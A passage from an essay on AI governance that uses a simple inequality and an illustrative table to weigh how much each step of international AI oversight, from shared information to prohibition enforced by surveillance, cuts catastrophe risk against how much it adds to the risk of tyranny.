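A simple inequality shows what supporters have to prove. Let R be the fall in the risk of catastrophe that oversight brings, T the chance of tyranny that it adds, and B how bad tyranny is compared with the catastrophe. If nothing else matters, oversight is worth having when

R > T × B.

The figures in the rest of this section are illustrative. Suppose oversight cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, so R is 6 percentage points, and tyranny is half as bad as the catastrophe, so B is 0.5. If oversight adds a 5 per cent chance of tyranny, the added harm is equivalent to 2.5 points of catastrophe risk, which is less than R, so oversight is worth having. If it adds 15 per cent, the added harm is 7.5 points and oversight is not worth having. The harm and benefit are equal when oversight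 adds a 12 per cent chance of tyranny.

The answer depends heavily on B. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, counts a tyranny from which humanity never recovers as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If the two are equally bad, the break-even point falls to 6 per cent. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters much smaller than extinction. If the catastrophe killed 15 per cent of people and the rest recovered, a thousand years of world tyranny might well be twice as bad, in which case oversight that added more than a 3 per cent chance of it would fail the test. Supporters who count smaller disasters to make the danger seem more likely must therefore accept a stricter limit on the risk of tyranny.

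T could even be negative. Bostrom argues that a careful surveillance project, begun in calm times, might prevent frightened governments from building a worse one during a crisis. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a crisis, and a 30 per cent chance that the hasty system would then lead to tyranny, which makes the risk 6 per cent without the careful project. If the careful project carried a 4 per cent risk and fully replaced the hasty one, it would reduce the chance of tyranny by 2 percentage points. The assumption that it would replace the hasty one is weak, since a panicked government might take over the existing system.

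A single calculation for "oversight" also hides the differences between its forms. The next table divides the unfavourable case, with its 15 per cent chance of tyranny, among the steps of the scale. Each row shows, in percentage points, what a step adds to the ones above it.

| Step added | Fall in catastrophe risk (R) | Added chance of tyranny (T) | T × 0.5 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
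| Common tests | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Inspection of large facilities | 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Licensing | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Prohibition, with surveillance to enforce it | 1 | 12.5 | 6.25 | −5.25 |
| All five | 6 | 15 | 7.5 | −1.5 |

The whole package fails, but the first four steps together bring a net gain of 3.75 points. Someone can therefore reject a world surveillance state and support inspectors in data centres without contradiction.

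The reverse mistake, which is easier to miss, is to accept the strictest part of the package because the package as a whole is better than having no overseer. Suppose the last step added only 2.5 points to the chance of tyranny, bringing the total down to 5 per cent. The whole package would then be comfortably better than no overseer. But the last step would still lower the risk of catastrophe by only 1 point while adding 1.25 points to the weighted risk of tyranny, so the world would do better to stop at licensing.

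Lost benefits would also count against the upper steps. Licensing passes so narrowly here that a modest delay to useful medicines could make it fail, whereas sharing accident reports delays hardly anything.

Prohibition does badly in the table because of the surveillance it requires, but some bans need little. Inspectors could enforce a ban on very large training runs by checking a few hundred data centres, which might threaten freedom no more than licensing does. Enforcing a ban on something people can do at home would require watching them at home. If better algorithms eventually made it possible to train dangerous AI on ordinary computers, the training ban would require this too, and its supporters would have to redo the calculation.
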